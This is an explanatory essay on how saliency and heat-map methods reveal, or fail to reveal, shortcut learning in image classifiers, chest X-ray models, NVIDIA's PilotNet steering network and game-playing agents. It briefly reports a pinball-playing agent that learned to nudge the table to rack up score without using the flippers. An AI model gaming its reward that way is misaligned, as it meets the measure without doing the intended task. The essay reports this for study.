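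The essay traces the story's likely origin to real work in the early 1960s. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built a simple network that recognised tanks in aerial photographs, and the Army agency that paid for it classified the final reports. In 2013 Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled a talk about such a network some fifty years earlier. He had suggested afterwards that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not say that anyone confirmed this. The essay argues that people repeated his objection until it was taken for a finding, while classification kept Kanal and Randall's account from the public. Kanal's group also removed overall brightness from its images, so its network may have been unable to make this mistake.

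### What the demonstration showed

Henderson and Rothe then asked whether Picasso could have helped the Army. They uploaded a photograph of a tank to the VGG16 network that came with the tool, and the network gave "tank" a probability of 94%. This probability hardly changed when they covered parts of the sky, but it fell sharply when they covered parts of the treads. The saliency map was brightest on the tank. When a patch hid some of the tread, the probability of "half-track" rose, which makes sense because a half-track has ordinary wheels at the front. On a photograph of a half-track, covering the wheels raised the probability of "tank".

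This is reasonable evidence that VGG16 recognised the vehicle in these photographs by its treads and wheels. It doesn't test the tank story, because nobody had trained this network on photographs of tanks on cloudy days and forests on sunny days. The developers chose a network they already knew was good at classifying tanks. To find out whether Picasso would have caught the Army's mistake, they would have had to train a network that made the same mistake and then draw its maps.

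It is possible to work out roughly what those maps would look like. As an earlier section explained, one patch barely alters overall brightness. The maps for three imaginary networks would therefore be:

| What the network needs to answer "tank" | Probability with a patch of sky covered | Probability with the treads covered |
|---|---|---|
| A tank | Stays high | Falls |
| A dim picture | Stays high | Stays high |
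| A tank in a dim picture | Stays high | Falls |

The sky looks unimportant in every case, even though two of the networks depend on the weather. The only useful clue is in the treads. If the result stays the same whichever part of the tank is covered, including the treads, something is wrong. The essay on the tank legend makes a similar point, that a heat map with no focus on the tank would alarm whoever drew it. But a network that needs both a tank and a cloudy day gives the same map as one that correctly detects tanks, and it would miss tanks in sunshine.

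### A watermark on the horse pictures

A map uncovered a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added to a widely used collection of photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 images in 20 classes. One was a neural network pretrained on other images. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small image patches statistically and has no learned convolutional layers. Both scored well on classes such as "horse", "car" and "train".

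The team drew heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where some pictures carried a line of text naming their source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which was distinctive of that class. People had used the collection for years without noticing this.

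Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse pictures, which considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse". The heat map had suggested the cue, and these edits showed that the classifier relied on it. The neural network did not use the tag, so it is a mistake to retell this case as one about neural networks.

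Picasso could probably have shown the same thing, because a patch can cover a tag in one corner. The user would have needed to upload a picture that had one. If a fifth of the horse pictures carry the tag, the chance that a random selection contains none of them is 0.8 multiplied by itself once for each picture:

| Horse pictures inspected | Chance that none has the tag |
|---|---|
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |
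| 20 | 1% |

If only one picture in a hundred had the tag, someone who looked at a hundred random pictures would have a 37% chance of missing it. A user who tested the classifier on horse pictures from elsewhere would never see the tag.

Sometimes the clue is something missing from the map. Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that had learned to play video pinball at better than human level. After long training, its maps no longer highlighted the flippers. The team watched it play and saw it nudge the virtual table to roll the ball back and forth over a scoring switch, without needing the flippers.

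### Sorting thousands of maps

The neural network in the horse study had a shortcut of its own, which the team missed when inspecting the heat maps of all 20 classes by hand. They found it with a method they call SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). A program computes the heat map of every image in a class and groups maps with similar patterns. A person then looks at the groups instead of at thousands of maps. For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse pictures fell into four groups. In one group the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding scenery. In the other two it relied on the source tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

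For the neural network's "aeroplane" class, the sorting produced clearly separate groups, one of which highlighted the borders of the image. The network accepted only square inputs, so the team had padded the rectangular photographs. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, because the edges of the photographs were sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the output, which confirmed the finding. An ordinary occlusion map might well have missed this, since a patch over one stretch of the border leaves the rest visible.

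SpRAy is better suited to discovering cues because the user doesn't have to suspect a particular one beforehand. The cue must still leave a recognisable pattern in the maps, and a person has to judge whether a group of maps reflects a sensible strategy. For example, someone might judge a group of aeroplane maps that highlights sky to be harmless. A cue that never appears in the analysed images will not form a group.

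### Tests with planted shortcuts

Discovering a shortcut like the horse tag doesn't show how many others people have missed. To measure that, an experimenter has to know in advance which shortcuts are there to be found. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted the shortcuts themselves.

The team trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50 on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dog breeds. The hand task was to sort X-rays into five groups by bone age. The team added one of three cues to every training image of a single class. The cues were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background.

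Next they checked that the network had learned the cue. They took images that the network had placed in another class, added the cue, and measured the share that moved into the class paired with the cue. If 180 of 200 images move, this score is 0.9. They counted a network as relying on the cue if the score was above 0.85. They called a network "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

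With both kinds of network available, they could ask how the maps behaved in different situations:

- *The tester knows the cue.* They took the network that relied on the cue, gave it images containing the cue, and measured how closely the map matched one that marks only the cue.
- *The tester doesn't know the cue.* They gave both networks images without it. If the two networks' maps look alike, nothing in them will warn the tester.
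- *There is nothing to find.* They gave the normal network images containing the cue. If its map highlights the cue anyway, the tester gets a false alarm.

They tested gradient saliency, Guided Backpropagation, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the image. The methods could detect the tag and the stripes when the tester knew what to look for, but did worse on the blur. None of them reliably revealed the shortcut to a tester who didn't know what to look for. The methods were also prone to highlighting the cue for networks that did not rely on it.

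The second result is almost unavoidable, because a picture without a tag has no tag for the map to highlight, and the network must be classifying it by something else. The same would apply to occlusion, which the team did not test. Occlusion should do better on false alarms, though, because covering a tag that the network doesn't use should barely change the output. The setting is also stricter than Lapuschkin's, where the collection included the tagged horses. A tester who draws maps only for clean images is much less likely to find the cue than one who uses images from the same source as the training data.

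### Do people notice?

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The team told one randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on spurious cues and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the classifier's predictions.

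No explanation helped people detect the problem if they had not been warned about possible cues. Among those who had been warned, the team found evidence of a benefit only for TCAV, and only when the cue was visible. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. The team found no evidence that SmoothGrad maps helped even the people who had been warned, although the measurements had shown that such maps can highlight a visible cue.

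An earlier study had more favourable results. In the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, the developers deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* recounts that almost all the participants identified the snow after seeing the explanations, and far fewer trusted the classifier. Snow is a large, familiar part of a scene and was visible in the pictures participants examined, so it is much easier to suspect than faint blur in an X-ray.

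*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation on the same scale, which the measures of Adebayo and colleagues did not allow. Even if a map contains a trace of the shortcut, the study with 200 people gives reason to doubt that a person could see it.

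To confirm a suspected cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map on images that contain the cue, for the class that the cue goes with. For the hospital tag, this means mapping the pre-puberty score on tagged X-rays. A map of an untagged X-ray, or of the score for an older age group, could easily fail to show the tag's influence.

### Chest X-rays and cues that people cannot see

Medical images contain many such cues. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) lists studies in which chest X-ray classifiers used the hospital where the image was taken, the letters that mark left and right, or a chest drain. Doctors insert this tube as treatment, so it identifies patients who already have a diagnosis. A radiologist could recognise the letters or the drain on a heat map. Networks can also predict a patient's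 sex or race from images in which specialists see no sign of it, and heat maps are little help with a cue that nobody can see.

In December 2025, Achara and colleagues proposed OSCAR, a method that replaces the inspection with statistics. Suppose a hospital suspects that its classifier uses the patient's sex to detect fluid around the lungs. OSCAR compares three networks:

1. The *tested network* is the classifier under suspicion.
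2. The *baseline network* does the same task, but its training data contain equal shares of sick and healthy patients among men and women.
3. The *attribute network* has learned to predict sex from the same kind of image.

A program draws a heat map of every test image for each network, normally with Grad-CAM. It divides each map into a grid, averages the values in each cell and ranks the cells from most to least important. The median rank of each cell over all the images gives one ranking per network. If the tested network uses sex as a cue, its ranking should resemble the attribute network's more than the baseline can explain.

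The measure of this is a partial correlation. With r for the ordinary correlation between two rankings, and T, A and B for the tested, attribute and baseline networks, it is

r(T,A given B) = [r(T,A) − r(T,B) · r(A,B)] / √[(1 − r(T,B)²)(1 − r(A,B)²)]

Here is a made-up example for a network that should recognise blond hair but may be using gender. The numbers are ranks, with 1 for the most important region:

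| Region | Baseline | Attribute | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Eyes | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Mouth | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Jaw | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The tested network's ranking has a correlation of 0.4 with the attribute network's and 0 with the baseline's. The correlation between the attribute and baseline rankings is −0.8. The partial correlation is therefore 0.4/√(1 − 0.64), or about 0.67. Four regions are far too few for a real test. Achara and colleagues use many more and check the result by shuffling the regions 10,000 times.

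### What OSCAR found

The team deliberately built biased training sets. In the hair-colour photographs, 4,975 of the 5,000 blond people were women and 4,975 of the 5,000 others were men. In the chest X-rays, 4,975 of the 5,000 patients with fluid around the lungs were female and 4,975 of the 5,000 without it were male. A third experiment looked at Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. For a ResNet-50, the partial correlations were 0.96 to 0.97 for hair, 0.90 to 0.92 for chest X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans.

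A useful test should also give a low value when there is no shortcut. As the team added people who broke the pattern, up to 40% of the training set, accuracy on the worst-served group rose and the correlations fell, towards zero for the chest X-rays and below zero for hair. By contrast, a probe that predicted sex from the chest X-ray network's activations did about equally well throughout. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.924 for the most biased ResNet-50 and 0.909 for the balanced one.

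Achara and colleagues then used the maps to change the networks' behaviour. They scaled the last feature maps down in the cells associated with gender or sex and up in those associated with the task. For comparison, they repeated this with the values moved to random places. They measured accuracy on the worst-served of the four groups, such as blond men:

| Network and task | Unchanged | OSCAR's cells | Random cells (average) |
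|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, hair colour | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Inception V3, hair colour | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Inception V3, chest X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

This is good evidence that OSCAR had found the right places for hair colour, particularly for the ResNet-50. For chest X-rays, the gain was small or absent. The team suggests that fluid does not always collect in the same place, so no fixed set of cells corresponds to the task. The cues for sex may also be spread across the image, for example as shadows of breast tissue. If so, a map of places is a poor guide to what needs correcting, as it is for the weather.

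In OSCAR's map of contributing cells, a cell scores highly when the tested and attribute networks depart from the baseline in the same direction, even if both depart downwards. In the made-up example, the eyes contribute most to the correlation because both networks rank them lower than the baseline would predict. A reader who took the highest-scoring cell for the location of the shortcut would therefore choose a region that neither network relies on much.

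OSCAR also works only if the images are aligned, so that a given cell covers the same part of the body or face in every image. Cropped faces and chest X-rays roughly meet this condition, but street scenes from a moving car do not. The baseline may also have learned shortcuts, and training two extra networks takes labelled data that a small hospital might lack.

Above all, the tester has to name the suspected attribute and have a label for it on the training images. Achara and colleagues say that their method needs no annotation of the shortcut, but this is true only of its position in the image, not of the attribute itself. The method would miss a difference between two scanners that nobody had recorded. Lapuschkin's clustering of heat maps can find a cue that nobody has named if the cue shows up as a pattern, but it has no statistical test like OSCAR's to measure how strongly the network's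 behaviour is associated with the cue.

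## What does NVIDIA's PilotNet respond to when it steers?

OSCAR needs images that line up with one another, but road scenes don't line up. Engineers working on steering networks need a separate picture of what the network responds to in each frame, ideally while the car is moving. NVIDIA built a method for this alongside PilotNet, a convolutional network that steered its test cars from 2016. The pictures highlighted lane lines, road edges and parked cars. To check that the steering depended on these things, the team shifted them sideways in the image and measured how the steering changed.

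### Learning to steer from 72 hours of driving

The first PilotNet takes one image from a front-facing camera and outputs one number. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes its nine layers. The first layer rescales the pixel values by a fixed rule. Five convolutional layers follow, three with five-by-five filters and a stride of 2, then two with three-by-three filters and a stride of 1. The last three layers are fully connected, meaning each value in them depends on every value in the previous layer.

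PilotNet's output is 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the turn the car should make. A bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02. A straight road gives 0, whereas r itself would be infinite. Negative values indicate a left turn and positive values a right turn.

Drivers recorded about 72 hours of video and steering, mostly in New Jersey. The team kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, and included extra frames from bends so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight. Training minimised the squared difference between the network's steering command and the driver's.

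People rarely drift out of their lane, so the recordings hardly ever show how to get back into it. The team therefore added images from cameras to the left and right, and images that software had shifted or rotated, each with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. To shift an image, the software assumed that everything below the horizon was flat ground, which distorted poles, trees and other cars. In 2016 the team thought these distortions didn't matter much for training, but a later version of PilotNet turned out to use them.

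On a typical drive from the team's office, the first PilotNet steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

The 2016 paper also shows the feature maps of the first two convolutional layers for two photographs. On an unpaved road the maps trace the outline of the road, and in a forest without a road they contain mostly noise. Bojarski and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to detect road features from steering commands alone, since nobody had marked road edges for it. The maps show that the outline was available to later layers. But an ordinary edge filter would also outline a dirt road, so showing that the outline came from training requires a comparison with an untrained copy of the network.

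### VisualBackProp, step by step

Shallow feature maps are sharp but full of irrelevant detail, and deep ones are coarse. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, assume that the deep maps contain mostly what the output needs, and use them to decide which of the shallow detail to keep:

1. Average all the feature maps in each convolutional layer, after ReLU, to get one map per layer.
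2. Enlarge the deepest averaged map to the size of the averaged map one layer below.
3. Multiply the two maps cell by cell.
4. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the next averaged map down, and continue until the result is the size of the image.
5. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. This is the mask.

Suppose the deepest layer has two feature maps, with rows (0, 2), (0, 1) and (0, 0), (0, 3). Their average has rows (0, 1) and (0, 2), and the next steps are:

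```
average    enlarged      map below     product
0 1        0 0 1 1       3 0 0 2       0 0 0 2
0 2        0 0 1 1       0 3 0 2       0 0 0 2
           0 0 2 2       3 0 2 0       0 0 4 0
           0 0 2 2       0 3 2 0       0 0 4 0
```

The lower map has a strong texture on the left, with values of 3, and a weaker line on the right, with values of 2. The texture disappears because the deeper layer does not respond on that side, and the line remains as sharp as it was in the lower map.

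To enlarge a map, the program copies each cell's value across a block the size of the layer's filter and adds the blocks where they overlap. The example uses a two-by-two filter with a stride of 2, so its blocks don't overlap. PilotNet's five-by-five filters with a stride of 2 produce blocks that overlap unevenly, so even a uniform map of ones becomes a fine checked pattern with values of 4, 6 and 9 away from the borders.

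PilotNet's deepest map is also very coarse. Early versions took an input 209 pixels wide and 65 high. Without padding, the layer sizes above reduce this to a single row of 19 cells. The deepest layer can therefore mark which columns of the image to keep, but all the vertical detail in the mask comes from lower layers.

### What the mask measures

Bojarski and colleagues back the method with a theorem. They treat the network as a set of pipes that carry each pixel's value upwards. A path P runs from pixel X through one activation in each layer to the last convolutional layer, and each step e of the path has a weight w_e, a learned constant b_e and an activation a_e at its upper end. They define the pixel's contribution as

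φ(X) = γ(X) · Σ_P Π_e [a_e / (a_e + b_e)] · w_e

where γ(X) is the value of the pixel. In words, the formula multiplies the factors along each path and adds up the paths. The theorem states that VisualBackProp instead computes

φ_VBP(X) = c · γ(X) · Σ_P Π_e a_e

where c is the same for every pixel. In the example, the 4 in the bottom row comes from a path with activations of 2 and 2.

Unlike the first formula, VisualBackProp leaves out the weights. For example, two paths from the same pixel might each have activations of 2 and 2 and constants of 0. If the weights are 1 and 1 on one path and 1 and −1 on the other, the first formula gives contributions of 4 and −4, which cancel to 0. VisualBackProp gives 4 for each path, for a total of 8.

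The team argues that the difference is small when the filters are small, because few paths start at each pixel. This is the weakest part of the argument. One of the paper's own test networks has three-by-three filters and 32 maps in each of its first two layers, and about 20,000 paths lead from a pixel to the second of its ten convolutional layers. Even a small number of paths would not make the weights equal.

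Even the exact formula covers only the convolutional layers. In PilotNet, three fully connected layers turn the last feature maps into a steering command, and none of their weights enters the mask. If those layers gave a strongly active map zero weight, the mask would still highlight the parts of the image that activated it. The mask also has no sign, so a lane line that pushes the steering left looks the same as one that pushes it right. Randomising the weights of the fully connected layers, as in the weight-randomisation checks, would leave the mask unchanged.

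### Layer-wise relevance propagation, the slower alternative

Bojarski and colleagues compared their method with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which, unlike theirs, starts from the network's output. LRP works back to the pixels layer by layer, dividing each value among the activations that fed into it in proportion to how much each one added to the sum.

Suppose the last layer outputs 3, the sum of +4 from a lane line and −1 from a shadow. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns 4 to the lane line and −1 to the shadow. These scores add up to the output, and their signs show which way each cue pushed the steering.

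This rule has several variants, and the choice of variant affects the maps. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) warns that LRP is sensitive to its settings and can be hard to tune. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) found that a variant of LRP that passes back only positive contributions gave almost identical maps for different outputs of the same network, with a similarity of 0.99. With the basic rule, the similarity was 0.59. *Saliency-R1* (2026) includes a newer variant among its baselines for models that answer questions about images.

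On the same graphics chip, VisualBackProp took 2.0 milliseconds per mask and LRP took 24.6, so VisualBackProp was about 12 times faster. PilotNet ran at 30 frames a second, or 33 milliseconds per frame, so LRP would have used most of the time available for each frame. VisualBackProp reuses feature maps that the network has already computed, and the team designed it to need less computation than a single forward pass.

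The team also reports that the two methods gave very similar masks, but it judged this by eye on example images, noting that no standard measure existed. The similarity is some evidence that leaving out the fully connected layers made little difference in those examples.

### What the masks highlighted

For the speed test and most of the examples, Bojarski and colleagues used two networks similar to PilotNet but with ten convolutional layers. They trained them on 190,000 images from a driving collection published by Udacity, an online school, and tested them on another 20,000. The masks had some consistent features:

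- Early in training they were diffuse, and over 32 passes through the data they settled on the lane markings.
- They left out markings that ran across the road, which have no bearing on steering.
- In shadow, they highlighted lane markings only in the gaps where light fell on them.
- In some scenes they highlighted other cars instead of lane markings.

In one pair of consecutive frames, the left lane marking disappeared and the mask's highlight moved to the right marking. The steering error changed from −2.65 to 3.21 degrees, which is consistent with the network switching cues, although one pair of frames is weak evidence. On one sharp turn, the network's steering was off by more than 20 degrees and the mask showed only a poor cue.

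Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, applied the method to PilotNet. The masks highlighted lane lines and the bottoms of cars, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a street without markings they highlighted parked cars, and on a country road they highlighted the grass at the edge. They also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, a type that had never appeared in the training data as far as the team knew.

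These are sensible things for a driver to use, but a picture that matches what people expect is weak evidence that PilotNet used them, for the reasons given in the Picasso section. This picture also leaves out the layers that compute the steering.

### Shifting the highlighted regions

The 2017 paper's main experiment addresses this gap by changing the input and measuring the output. Bojarski and colleagues marked every pixel where the mask exceeded a threshold, widened these regions by 30 pixels, and treated everything else as background. They then shifted only the highlighted regions, only the background, or the whole image sideways. For each size of shift, they recorded the median change in PilotNet's steering output, 1/r, over 200 images.

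Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. The paper reports these results in a plot and in prose, without a table.

Shifting the highlighted regions avoids some of the problems of covering them with a grey square. A shifted lane line is still a lane line, and it appears where a camera would record it if the car had drifted. All the highlighted regions move together, so the network can't use one lane line to make up for a change in the other. If the network had relied heavily on something in the background, that cue would have stayed in place and weakened the steering response.

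The main weakness is that the paper doesn't report how much of the image the widened regions covered. The 30 pixels are meant to allow for the receptive fields of the deeper layers, which matches the formula in the first section. By that formula, an activation in PilotNet's last convolutional layer has a receptive field of 1 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 61 pixels, or 30 on each side of its centre. But the image is only 65 pixels high, so one highlighted pixel in the middle would grow into a region covering 61 of the 65 rows. Two upright lane lines, far enough apart that their widened regions didn't overlap, would cover 122 of the 209 columns, or 58% of the image, and slanting ones would cover more.

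If the highlighted regions usually covered more than half of the image, shifting them would be much like shifting the whole image, almost wherever they were. The experiment lacked a control that shifted regions of the same size and shape in the wrong places, such as those in the mask from a different frame. If the steering response to that shift were much smaller than the response to shifting the highlighted regions, it would show that the original mask covered the parts of the road PilotNet relies on.

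The result also has two smaller limitations. PilotNet had trained on images shifted as a whole, but not on images in which one part had slid over another, so the partial shifts were outside its training distribution. The result is also a median, so the steering could have ignored the highlighted regions in nearly half of the 200 images without changing the median much.

The experiment is good evidence that PilotNet steered mainly by something in or near the highlighted regions. It doesn't show that each highlighted object mattered, because a parked car that had no effect on the steering would have moved along with a lane line that did.

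### A later PilotNet that steered by the wrong cue

Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that PilotNet could by then drive about 500 kilometres on highways before a human had to take over. It no longer produced a steering command, because the path a car follows for a given steering angle also depends on the car and the road surface. Instead, it planned seven paths at once, such as staying in the lane, changing to the left lane or taking an exit, and a navigation system picked one.

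A monitor in the car still showed a saliency map made by averaging, enlarging and multiplying feature maps. The seven paths share their convolutional layers and differ only in the fully connected layers that follow, so the map was the same for all seven. It could not show why the path for a lane change went left while the others went straight.

In mid-2019, the team found that PilotNet had learned a shortcut. New versions kept improving in NVIDIA's simulator but became less stable on real roads. The simulator replays recorded video and shifts each frame to match where the simulated car would be, assuming flat ground, as was done for the training images. The first hint came when recordings of lane changes accidentally got into the tests, and networks trained only to stay in their lane followed the human driver's lane changes perfectly. They had learned to choose the path that kept the distortions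 from shifting the frames small, which was the path the human had driven.

To measure this, the team drove the same stretch of highway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and ran the network in simulations based on each recording. With y_L and y_R for the network's average distance from the lane centre in the two simulations, ȳ for the average of the two, and h_L and h_R for the human's distances, the score is

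½ · |(y_L − ȳ)/h_L + (y_R − ȳ)/h_R| × 100%

If the human drove 1 metre left of the centre and then 1 metre right, a network that ignores the distortions would take the same line both times and score 0%. One that drifts half a metre towards the human's side each time would score 50%. Networks tuned for the simulator often scored above 50%. The team then trained networks to follow the hand-marked centre of the lane instead of the human's path, and scores fell below 5%.

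This test reveals more than the saliency map does about what those networks relied on, because it changes only the suspected cue and measures the driving. Bojarski and colleagues list the saliency map among their tools for finding hidden bugs, but in their account odd behaviour exposed this one. The map would have been a poor way to find it, because some of the distortions were too subtle for people to see and the networks used them even in synthetic images of perfectly flat ground.

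### How others have used the method

Papers differ on what VisualBackProp shows. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) calls it an efficient heuristic for finding which pixels influence the output, and notes that researchers have also applied it to lidar images, which record distances by laser. *Multimodal End-to-End Learning for Autonomous Steering in Adverse Road and Weather Conditions* (2020) used it to draw masks for the camera and lidar parts of one network, and more accurately describes these masks as showing the areas that cause activation in the last convolutional layer.

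Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested whether the masks contain useful information. They trained a small PilotNet on 54,000 frames, then trained a second network to predict the first one's steering error from its masks. They counted errors of more than five degrees as unsafe. For steering angles up to 30 degrees, the second network caught 42% of the unsafe cases when given masks and 18% when given camera images instead. Between 30 and 60 degrees it caught 56% with masks and 51% with images, and above 60 degrees it caught 68% with either.

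Their table doesn't include false alarms, and a network that always raised the alarm would catch 100%. Even without that problem, the result would show only that a mask can reveal when PilotNet is likely to fail, for instance because the road is hard to see.

Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, trained lane-keeping networks with the same convolutional layer design but different recurrent parts, which carry information from frame to frame. They added noise to the camera image and measured how much each network's VisualBackProp mask changed. The masks changed least for two of the team's own biologically inspired designs.

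However, VisualBackProp leaves out the recurrent part, which was the part being compared. As Farsang and Grosu point out, the recurrent part affects the convolutional layers during training, so the masks reflect it indirectly. But two networks could have equally stable masks and use the highlighted features very differently. Stability is also a weak test, since a mask that never changed would get a perfect score.

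In *The Application of Attribution Methods to Explain an End-To-End Model*, Chalom (2024) repeated NVIDIA's set-up with six convolutional networks and applied Grad-CAM, which takes the network's output into account. He added up each heat map's values for each type of object in the scene, such as road or vehicle. By this measure, only three of the six networks had learned anything meaningful about the scene. Two deliberately simple networks scored well on part of the training data but poorly elsewhere, and their heat maps had overall values close to zero.

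Recent driving networks often receive other inputs along with camera images. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) warns that relevance maps for the internal neurons of such a network can be misleading, partly because a neuron may be responding to the car's own state, such as its speed, which no map of the image can show. The paper suggests removing one camera or other input at a time to see which neurons this affects.

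*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) tests the link from activations to driving that VisualBackProp leaves out. It splits a planning network's activations into separate features and records which ones respond when an edit turns a green light red or adds a stop sign or a pedestrian. Then it amplifies each of those features and runs the planner again. Features that responded more strongly to the edits tended to increase braking when amplified. The comparison covers only the most responsive features for each edit and shows that they can cause braking. To find out whether the planner needs them to brake, a tester would have to switch them off while the red light is in view.

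## Do highlighted regions change the decision when they are altered?

NVIDIA's team simultaneously shifted everything that PilotNet's mask highlighted, so the steering response could not show which of the highlighted objects mattered. Finding out requires altering them separately. Three studies tested heat maps in roughly this way, on a steering network in 2017, on game-playing networks in 2019 and on a planner for simulated cars in November 2026. All three found that bright areas were often a poor guide to what the network's output depended on.

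### A steering network with an attention layer

Some networks compute a heat map as part of their normal operation. An attention layer gives each location in the feature maps an attention weight and multiplies the activations there by it, so locations with small weights contribute less to the output. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) added such a layer to a steering network with five convolutional layers like PilotNet's.

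The last of these layers turns an image of 80 by 160 pixels into 64 feature maps of 10 by 20 cells, or 200 locations. The network computes a score for each location from the activations there and its memory of earlier frames. Softmax turns the 200 scores into weights that add up to 1. If the network weighted all locations equally, each would get 0.005.

Unlike a VisualBackProp mask, these weights take part in computing the steering command, but they don't necessarily explain it. A weight shows only how strongly the layer passes on a location's activations, which later layers may not use. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. The attention layer has to pass these areas on so that the rest of the network can detect any signs there, even if the leaves then have no effect on the steering.

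Adding attention did not make the steering less accurate. The table gives the average error on test video, in degrees, compared with what the human driver did:

| Driving data | Without attention | With attention (three settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai, highway and city | 2.54 | 2.44 to 2.56 |
| Hyundai research centre, highway | 1.27 | 1.18 to 1.25 |
| Udacity, city | 4.12 | 4.15 to 4.19 |

The differences are tiny compared with the spread of the errors, which was between 1.6 and 5 degrees. The tests used only recorded video, so we can't tell from them whether a car steered by either network would stay on the road.

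### Covering the blobs one at a time

Kim and Canny then checked which of the highlighted areas affected the steering. Their program works as follows:

1. It enlarges the attention map to the size of the image and blurs it.
2. It scatters random points over several consecutive frames, placing more points where the weights are high.
3. It groups points that lie close together in space and time, and discards isolated ones. Each group is a blob.
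4. It draws an outline around one blob, sets all the pixels inside to zero, which makes them black, and runs the network again.
5. If this has no effect on the steering, it deletes the blob from the map. It then repeats the test for the next blob.

The filtering deleted 62% of the blobs on the Comma.ai data and 58% on the Hyundai data. Kim and Canny call these blobs spurious, and call the filtering causal because it keeps only areas with a measured effect. Someone who assumed that every highlighted area in the unfiltered map affected the decision would therefore have been wrong about more than half of them.

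These percentages could be too high or too low, for the same reasons that occlusion maps mislead. The program deletes both lane lines if either is enough to steer by, and it may keep a blob only because the black shape disturbed the network. Kim and Canny report no control with shapes of the same size where the attention weights were low. They also don't say how small a change in steering had to be to count as no effect.

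Another problem is that the method section describes measuring the drop in prediction accuracy rather than the change in steering. If a shadow pulls the steering the wrong way, covering it makes the prediction more accurate. A test that looked only for drops in accuracy would remove the shadow from the map, even though the network was responding to it.

The filter also never covers areas with low attention weights, so it can't find a cue that the attention map missed. Testing each blob requires another run of the network. In the discussion, Kim and Canny suggest blanking out activations in the last convolutional layer instead, which would avoid rerunning the earlier layers. But one cell there covers too much of the image to separate neighbouring objects cleanly.

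Kim and Bansal (2020) later tried to make the attention map itself more selective in *Attentional Bottleneck*. They worked at Waymo with a planner that receives top-down drawings of the road and nearby vehicles. An ordinary attention layer gave vague maps and made the planned path less accurate. They then forced the attended information through a single short list of numbers and gave the planner the road layout separately. The maps became much sparser, and the planned path was slightly more accurate than without attention.

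A sparse map is easier to read but can still be wrong. When Kim and Bansal removed vehicles or changed a red light to green in a few example scenes, the attention moved to other plausible cues, for example from the vehicles ahead to a stop sign. This shows that the map responds to the scene, but not that the planned path depended on the highlighted cue. In some failures, the map left out the oncoming lanes at an intersection, and Kim and Bansal could not tell whether the planner had ignored those lanes or had used them without the map showing it.

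### Testing claims about game-playing networks

People often read much more into a heat map than that the highlighted area matters. In the game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. If the ball breaks a tunnel through the wall, it can bounce around behind the bricks and destroy many of them. Heat maps of trained networks often highlight the tunnel, and researchers took this as evidence that the networks had learned to aim for it.

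Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed such claims about agents, which are networks that use rewards to learn which actions to choose. They found 46 claims based on heat maps in 11 papers. Only three of the claims came with an experiment to check them. Some could hardly be checked, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

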